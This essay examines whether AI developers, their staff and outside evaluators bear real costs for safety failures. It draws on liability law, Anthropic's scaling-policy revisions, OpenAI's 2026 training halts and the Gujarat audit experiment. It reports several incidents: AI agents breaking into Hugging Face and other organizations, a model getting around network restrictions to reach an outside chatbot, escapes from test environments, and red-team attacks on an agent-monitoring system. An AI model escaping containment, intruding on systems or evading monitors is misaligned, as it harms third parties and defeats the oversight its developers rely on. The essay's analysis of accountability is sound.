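Developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insured itself against new AI risks for up to $300 million, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims. A company that pays from its own funds has more to lose than one with full insurance. Insurance of $300 million would easily cover most claims over a single death, but it would be small compared with the damage from a cyberattack that left a large city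 without power. Once the insurance ran out, victims would depend on the developer's remaining assets, which brings back the judgment-proof problem.

### What founders and staff stand to lose

Most founders and many employees of AI developers own shares in their companies, so they lose money if a scandal lowers the share price. They also gain if the company releases products sooner. Suppose an early release would raise a company's share price by 10% if all goes well, but lower it by 30% if it causes a scandal. A shareholder who thinks only of money should favour the early release unless the chance of a scandal is above 25%. The number of people hurt matters to this calculation only if it affects the share price.

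Employees can also sell their shares before anything goes wrong. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. They will keep that money whatever happens to OpenAI later. Selling some shares is sensible for someone whose job and savings depend on the same company, but it leaves them with less to lose if harm caused by the company's systems lowers the share price.

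Leaders' financial stakes in their companies vary. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. If that is still true, a fall in its value would hurt him mainly through his job and reputation. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he and his co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge means they personally have less to gain or lose from changes in the company's share price.

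Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argues that AI leaders can make billions from decisions while "risking nothing personally if their mistakes expose us all to danger". This slightly overstates the case, because courts could still hold Altman liable in the suits that name him, and any executive can lose their reputation. But Tsetis invests in Anthropic and xAI, so he presumably doesn't want AI companies to fail. He says that when he ran a hair-growth supplement company, his personal legal responsibility for the products' safety kept him awake at night. He points out that an AI executive who misstates revenue to investors can face similar personal consequences, while one who releases a dangerous product mostly leaves the company to pay.

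No chief executive is known to have lost pay or his job over either of the 2026 incidents. Altman was still running OpenAI at the end of October, three months after the company disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The board had dismissed him in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but he was back within five days. A law firm's review for the company later concluded that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal.

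Staff with little power may have more to lose by objecting. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic to warn about the dangers of AI, while colleagues who shared some of his concerns stayed. Employees who leave also give up future pay and usually any shares they have not yet earned.

### The dispute over a liability shield

Coxon's warning and Hubinger's estimate of the danger led to an argument about who should be responsible. In a September 2026 CNBC interview, Bessent accused the AI companies of admitting to a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking the government for a "liability shield". He said the administration would refuse. "They can slow down any time they want to," he added, according to Pringle.

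In Pringle's account of their own statements that month, neither Amodei nor Altman asked the government to excuse AI companies from paying for harm. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and suggested that the US government would have to help coordinate international safety standards and make them legally binding. Altman told Fortune that governments should put guardrails around the technology. Hubinger was giving his own opinion, not negotiating for Anthropic.

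In March 2025, OpenAI had asked for something closer to a liability shield. In its proposals for the US government's AI Action Plan, it suggested a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. Companies that joined would receive protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. Bessent's accusation therefore had some basis in OpenAI's earlier proposal, even if it poorly described what Amodei and Altman were asking for in September.

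Binding standards could still protect developers in court. Under a negligence rule, a company that followed an official standard could argue that it had taken reasonable care, and the weaker the standard, the more valuable that defence would be. If the standard also required outside testing or delayed a release, the company would have to give up something in return.

Bessent's refusal leaves developers with the liability they already had. It doesn't help victims prove their cases or ensure that a developer could pay them. In late September, leaders of several large AI companies signed an accord at the White House that promised internal risk controls, independent audits and board oversight, but the accord is voluntary. Bessent is right that any of these companies could slow down without permission, but one that did so alone would lose ground to its rivals, which is presumably why Amodei wanted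 the rules to bind all of them.

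## Have AI developers kept safety commitments when that was costly?

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework included a promise to stop development if necessary, even if its competitors did not. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which AI capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar documents. A developer gives up little by publishing one, so by itself it is no better evidence of intent than Uganda's anti-corruption laws were. Better evidence is whether a developer kept its commitments when it would have gained by breaking them.

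### Anthropic's promise to halt alone

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set numbered AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. In a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models improved faster than the company could comply with its own safety procedures.

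The promise was never quite absolute. From October 2024, a footnote let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Going ahead because of rivals was still an exception to the default of waiting.

Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. It turned on the third level of safeguards, including programs called classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build better classifiers, and says it met the standard at reasonable cost. Eight days before turning on the safeguards, though, it had narrowed the security part of the standard, which no longer required it to stop theft by employees with access to the systems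 that handle its models. Guarding against trusted staff is very hard, so the change may have been sensible. Still, an insincere company might well have kept the rule too, because Anthropic had just made it easier to follow and the remaining burden was manageable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made a promise to delay the exception rather than the rule. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the most significant update to the policy so far. Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations involving "highly capable" models, depending on what competitors do. For now, "highly capable" means that a model could compress two years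 of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

| If Anthropic has a highly capable model but no strong argument that it is safe | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor is close to having such a model | Wait | Delay for as long as Anthropic has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has a strong safety argument | Wait | Delay until Anthropic's safety is at least as good as theirs |
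| A close competitor goes ahead without a strong safety argument | Wait, unless Anthropic used the footnote | No promise to delay |

In the first situation, Anthropic would lose little by waiting. In the second it could lose a good deal, but the promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every such competitor has made its case. It would lose the most by halting alone in the third situation, where it no longer makes that promise.

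Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but it had not shown that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, no company could build the strictest safeguards by itself. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which described the highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

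The first reason justifies choosing a better trigger, but not dropping the halt. The third is odder, because Anthropic had written the promise for exactly the case in which a company can't build the required safeguards. The main argument is that if one careful developer stopped while the others went on, the least careful would set the pace, as Anthropic wrote. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same point to TIME, objecting to unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". As in Tan's model, waiting achieves nothing if the rival will go ahead anyway. That may be correct, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. Since then, it had mainly learned that governments would not soon restrain them.

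Anthropic says it considered keeping the old wording and defining the higher levels so loosely that compliance would be easy, but rejected this option. That counts in its favour. The looser definitions would have drawn much less criticism, so a company interested only in appearances would probably have chosen them.

Anthropic says the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". This means it withdrew the promise before keeping it required much sacrifice, and nobody can now find out whether it would have kept it. A sincere company that had changed its mind might revise a policy at that point, but so might an insincere one that wanted to avoid the coming sacrifice. Suppose the sincere company had a 40% chance of doing so and the insincere one an 80% chance. An observer who started at even odds should then lower the chance that the promise was genuine from one in two to one in three, which is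 far from proof that it was insincere.

The revision is stronger evidence about promises of this type than about Anthropic's motives. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. A critic replied that employees had told him so explicitly more than a dozen times. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document and changed it openly, so the charge is debatable. But a company can't bind itself with a policy it is free to change, and anyone who relied on the halt had overestimated how firm it was. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, which still has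 an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

### Promises to publish

Developers have more frequent chances to keep easier promises. In July 2023, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to publish reports on the abilities, limits and risks of significant new models. Keeping that commitment takes staff time and perhaps a few weeks' delay.

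Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, on March 25, 2025 without a safety report. It published a short one about three weeks later. Google said the release had been experimental, although the public could already use the model. It published safety documentation for Gemini 3 Pro at launch that November.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. The next day, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to continue publishing its safety findings "with each frontier model release". The GPT-4.1 release was consistent with that wording, but OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier models.

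These lapses are weak evidence of whether a company means what it promises, bad as they look, because the promises were easy to keep, and genuine and performed institutions behave much alike when that is so. Late reports are better evidence of haste than of insincerity.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) broke the commitments into specific points and scored the 16 companies that had signed them on what each had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, with an average a little over half. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, all scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

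A zero here means that a company has published nothing that counts, but a company with strong security may prefer not to describe it. A company can also score well despite weak safeguards. OpenAI received the top score eleven months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The uncertainty is partly due to the commitments themselves, which were often vaguely worded and which the White House created no mechanism for checking. The scores therefore show which companies explain their practices, but they can't distinguish genuine commitments from performed ones because the rubric doesn't measure whether a company gave anything up to keep a promise.

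The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has the same weakness, though it covers more than promises. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight developers on their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, a D or slightly lower. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it is not neutral, but its ranking of the leading companies broadly matches that of the 2025 study.

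### OpenAI's halts

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, had its first expensive test in August 2026. The 2025 version sets two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". It commits OpenAI not to release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and to have safeguards during development too if a model reaches "Critical". An internal group recommends what is sufficient, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

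A clause in the 2025 version also says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Like Anthropic's footnote, this clause weakens the commitment when competitive pressure is greatest.

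On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, all without human help. The company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's framework required this, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. OpenAI did not argue that the evidence was only preliminary or that rivals were close behind, though it could have, and its August statements don't mention the framework's clause on rivals.

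Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a broader halt, prompted by Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face. A second halt followed in September. Both halts involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success.

| | Halt disclosed on August 18 | Halt of September 20 to October 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might have reached the Critical level | A research model got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot |
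| Length | Two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold afterwards | 11 days |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, and running them with tools |
| Cost that OpenAI disclosed | "Great cost and delays" to research, and monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing it covers | The model involved will not resume training, and OpenAI will start a new run |

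The first column draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and most of the second on TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the August halt as a pause in some aspects of training, and smaller runs continued throughout. Together the two halts lasted 25 days, or about 7% of a year. OpenAI did not say how much money they cost, but customers could still use its existing products, so it probably lost mostly time against its competitors.

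A company with no interest in safety might also have stopped in August, because its agents had just broken into another firm's systems and a second break-in could have brought more lawsuits and tighter regulation. The pause on Astra is somewhat better evidence of concern for safety, since OpenAI had made a specific promise in advance and kept it by treating a doubtful case as a dangerous one.

The September halt is better evidence still. The escape did little known harm. A model working on a research question had found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to ask another company's chatbot for help. OpenAI could have closed the gap and carried on, but it stopped all its most capable models and decided not to continue the one that had escaped. This went further than a plain reading of its written promise required, because the framework ties safeguards to a model's abilities,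 not to escapes. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's agents also escaped from a test environment in 2026 and broke into three organizations. Anthropic's policy doesn't require a halt after an escape either.

By September, however, OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny, and the Senate was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. By late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In those circumstances, the public relations benefit of a visible halt may have outweighed the losses from stopping. The halt was also short, and OpenAI could expect to resume. Neither halt shows what the company would do if stopping meant letting a rival overtake it permanently.

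The September escape also tested a rule that OpenAI had announced only a month before. The rule gives staff 30 minutes, once monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the work. On September 20 the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody stopped the run by hand until two and a half hours later. If the alert was of the most serious kind, OpenAI missed its deadline by about two hours. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. This looks like a failure of competence, as with Uganda's procurement officials, since nobody at OpenAI stood to gain from the shutdown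 failing.

During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found before resuming. By November 18, it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its most advanced training no longer had live internet access and that a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes address what went wrong in September, and they also make training slower or harder, which is a good sign that the company was learning and not just making its rules easier to follow.

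OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and says it wants rules that cover all of training as well as release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published three days before it resumed, argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. If the new framework's text would have required the September halt, OpenAI will have turned a voluntary act into a promise that it can visibly break. What happens to the clause on rivals matters even more, because that clause determines whether the promise holds when OpenAI has the most to lose by keeping it.

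The new promises may still be easy to withdraw. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how it meets laws such as California's. The Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law, and OpenAI can presumably drop those legally.

### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

Anthropic's most costly known stand was over how Claude could be used, not over halting. The company had long restricted what customers could do with Claude. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

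The government responded in February by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally used to keep suspect suppliers out of military systems. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, but the larger threat was losing other customers. The Pentagon wanted to stop all military suppliers from doing business with the company, according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*, and many large firms supply the military. A judge in California suspended the designation in March, which eased fears that Anthropic would become "an industry pariah".

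In August the same judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the designation had hindered the company's work with government clients and its ability to compete. The ruling did not win the business back. The department had moved about two-thirds of its systems away from Anthropic by June, according to MeriTalk, and planned to finish by September 30, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*.

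Then on September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a designation under another law. The majority found that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department thought it had paid for. Keeping promises to others can therefore make a supplier a risk to a customer that wants no conditions. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

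This case distinguishes genuine commitments from performed ones better than any other case involving a company. Anthropic could have avoided the loss by accepting three words in a contract. It knew that the government was willing to punish it, and it was still refusing seven months later. A company that kept its limits only for show would probably have given in or agreed to vague wording that let both sides claim success.

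The refusal may also have helped Anthropic's reputation with customers and recruits who dislike surveillance. But Anthropic could not have counted on that in February, when it risked losing customers well beyond the military. The loss was also only partial, since the department kept seeking a contract with Anthropic right after the designation, and officials later discussed using its Mythos model. Anthropic may therefore have guessed that the government needed it too much to cut it off permanently.

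The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic meant its limits on two uses of Claude, though those limits didn't cover surveillance of foreigners or weapons with some human control. It is weak evidence of whether the company would stop training a dangerous model. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally in the same month that it defied the Pentagon, so a single overall verdict on the company would be misleading. One explanation that fits both decisions is that Anthropic will give up revenue for its principles, but not its position among the leading developers, which it believes it needs to make AI safer. If that is right, its promises are most reliable when keeping them costs only money.

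### Employees who risked their shares

Individual employees have sometimes faced clearer choices than their companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI grew more capable. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, by his estimate at least 85% of his family's wealth.

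Kokotajlo kept his shares in the end. After journalists revealed the terms in May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former employees from the agreements. His decision is still just as strong as evidence, because he expected to lose the money when he made it. Like Taleb and Sandis's reckless drivers, he should be judged by the risk he took, not the outcome.

Spence's condition explains why the refusal was so informative. Suppose a reputation for integrity is worth $300,000 to any former employee, and being free to speak is worth another $2 million to one who is deeply worried about AI. Refusing to sign costs either kind of employee $1.7 million. The worried employee gets $2.3 million in return, while one who only wants the reputation gets $300,000, so only the worried employee would refuse. Kokotajlo's refusal therefore shows that he was sincere, though not that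 he was right about OpenAI.

The episode is also evidence about OpenAI, whose stated mission is to benefit all of humanity but whose terms put a very high price on telling the public about problems. It dropped the terms once they were public and embarrassing to keep, as both a genuine and a performed institution would have done.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Each signer risked much less than a lone critic would, because an employer can punish one critic but can hardly dismiss several hundred of the people it needs most. The letter also did not require anyone to stop work or give up pay. Some signers may have worried about their careers, since the leaders of the largest companies did not publicly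 back a slowdown until September. But a signature alone doesn't show whether someone would resign over the issue, as Jacob Coxon did that month, or merely agrees with the letter.

The number of signatures still shows that concern about the pace of AI was common among people who knew the work from the inside. Kokotajlo's refusal revealed a great deal about one person, and few others would have made the same sacrifice. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. If it keeps that promise, criticism from its staff will be weaker evidence of their sincerity, but the public will probably hear more of it.

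## Do those who check AI developers have anything to lose?

Outsiders can rarely see whether an AI developer keeps its safety promises, so they rely on evaluators with inside access. An evaluator can also be a performed institution, if it inspects a company and then reports whatever suits that company. The best experiment on what makes checkers honest was done in factories in Gujarat, in western India.

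Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the samples. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to act on and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

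For two years, the researchers and the regulator changed the rules for about half of 473 plants:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made surprise visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

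Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and these readings were often just below it. The new rules cut false readings by 80%, to about 6%. The plants then reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's audits under one set with its audits under the other and found the same effect, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. A change in rewards turned a performed audit into a largely genuine one while many of the same firms carried on, although Taleb values removal above deterrence.

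The researchers made the changes as a package and can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, for example, a plant could still pay its assigned auditor for a good report. The repeat measurements also made lying risky. If an auditor falsified ten readings and each had a separate 20% chance of being measured again, there was an 89% chance that at least one would be checked.

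### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, a place in its offices and access to its internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the access "employee-like" and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR will publish its results and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic supplies the equipment and can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

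In August, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, partly to pay for risk assessments. It therefore needs fees from developers less than Gujarat's auditors needed fees from factories. The donors' identities also matter, because a donor may own shares in a developer.

Anthropic controls the access, however. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, mainly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. IndyMac's experience shows, though, that a supervisor whose access is secure may still miss the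 danger.

So far, METR has published criticism of Anthropic without losing access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Five months later, Anthropic gave METR wider access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went on to say that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

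Both times, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, so neither finding would have forced the company to stop anything. Nobody knows how long an evaluator would keep its access if it concluded that Anthropic should halt its most valuable project.

Redaction is already a problem. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it might help other developers move faster. Redaction was less of a problem in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

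Anthropic's reason may be sound, and METR was free to tell readers that important evidence was missing. But readers cannot repeat METR's reasoning the way the engineering colleges could repeat a measurement. Even with all the evidence, they might struggle to tell whether METR was wrong. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

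An evaluator that misses a danger therefore risks mainly its reputation, and only if somebody can show that it should have known better. Suppose an evaluator suspects a problem that would be expensive for the developer to fix. If it publishes, it has a 20% chance of losing access that it values at $10 million, so the expected cost is $2 million. If it stays silent, there is a 5% chance that the problem causes serious harm. If that happens, there is a 30% chance that people trace the harm to the evaluator's silence, which would cost it $20 million in reputation. The expected cost of silence is only $300,000. If a second team rechecked a fifth of the evaluator's work and reliably caught such omissions, that cost would rise to more than $4 million. METR's record suggests that it cares about more than this calculation, but a future evaluator might not.

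### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, who must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with employees it has not pre-approved |
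| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, and no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

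Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs, approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a larger assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating a second project while it finishes its first report, which would give it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

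OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that no payment depended on the results. That last condition prevents OpenAI from buying a particular answer, but an assessor may still hope to be hired again. A developer can also offer larger rewards than repeat business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but few assessors could expect a comparable reward from the public for finding a fault.

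The rules on publication have improved. OpenAI's 2025 contracts required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything. Under Apollo's new terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential.

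OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but a long delay could also keep the public from learning about a danger until after a model's release. OpenAI's leaders may hear sooner, because Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the board committee that oversees safety.

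NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff, who often know what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

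Employees who talk to assessors may have more to lose than the assessors do. Koch, who works with AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI's recent firings show the danger of leaving oversight to the companies. If employees have to worry about being fired, a rule that brings OpenAI into their conversations with assessors will probably discourage some of the most useful ones.

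### Governments, Illinois and a standards body

Taxpayers fund the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, so neither depends on developers for money. Both test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its agreements with them as voluntary, so OpenAI could presumably end them. An institute that missed a danger might face an embarrassing inquiry, though its staff would probably keep their salaries. If it published an unwelcome finding, it could lose the developer's cooperation and perhaps the support of ministers who want to attract AI companies.

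Under an Illinois law signed in July 2026, large AI developers will no longer be able to refuse independent audits, which will be required every year starting in 2028. The law is the first in any American state to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Gujarat's experience suggests that compulsory audits are not enough. A factory there that failed to submit one could lose its water and electricity. The state set qualifications for auditors, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and could strike them off for false reports. These rules did not prevent the 29% of false readings, because a plant could still choose a lenient auditor and regulators seldom checked the results. How well Illinois's compulsory audits work will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on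 whether anyone repeats a sample of their work.

An industry standards body could separate an auditor's pay from any one client. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers and is funded mainly by their fees. If the AI body collected money from all developers and assigned the testers itself, it would resemble Gujarat's central fund. But Gujarat's factories did not run that fund. If developers jointly controlled the standards body, they could agree to be lenient with each other.

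Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies test each other's models. A rival has a strong reason to look hard for faults, since it gains when a competitor has to delay a release. For the same reason, it might exaggerate them, so somebody neutral would have to confirm them.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing could become a "checkbox exercise" unless developers had to fix what the testers found. A bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would at least make embedded evaluators mandatory. OpenAI supports the bill, which would end its own freedom to send evaluators away but would also bind its rivals.

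### Can a checker have a stake without being biased?

Many people would say that a checker should have nothing at stake. Courts take this view of judges, and Anthropic's rule against equity applies it to evaluators. An evaluator who owned shares in Anthropic would lose money by reporting a serious fault, and one who had bet against the shares would gain by inventing one. Even a penalty for missing dangers could distort the results without a penalty for false alarms, because the safest policy for the evaluator would be to condemn every model.

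The objection applies to a stake in the verdict, but Gujarat's auditors had a stake in accuracy. Their second-year pay depended on how closely their readings matched someone else's, so they had no reason to favour either the factory or its critics. Before the reform, they had a stake in the verdict because a plant that got a bad report could hire another auditor the following year. A ban on owning shares, like the one for bank supervisors, also keeps evaluators from having a stake in the verdict.

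Paying for accuracy requires finding out who was accurate, which is difficult when the danger is a catastrophe that has not happened. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution by the economist David Rahman, in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A standards body could do this by hiding known faults in some of the models it sends to evaluators. It could reward those who found the faults, deduct pay for false alarms and stop using those who repeatedly did badly. This would give evaluators frequent feedback about a rare danger, but it would test only for faults that somebody already knows how to plant.

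Evaluators also do some work that developers can easily check. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI can try each attack, so it could easily detect an invented weakness. A report that a system has no weaknesses is much harder to check.

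### Forecasters and their records

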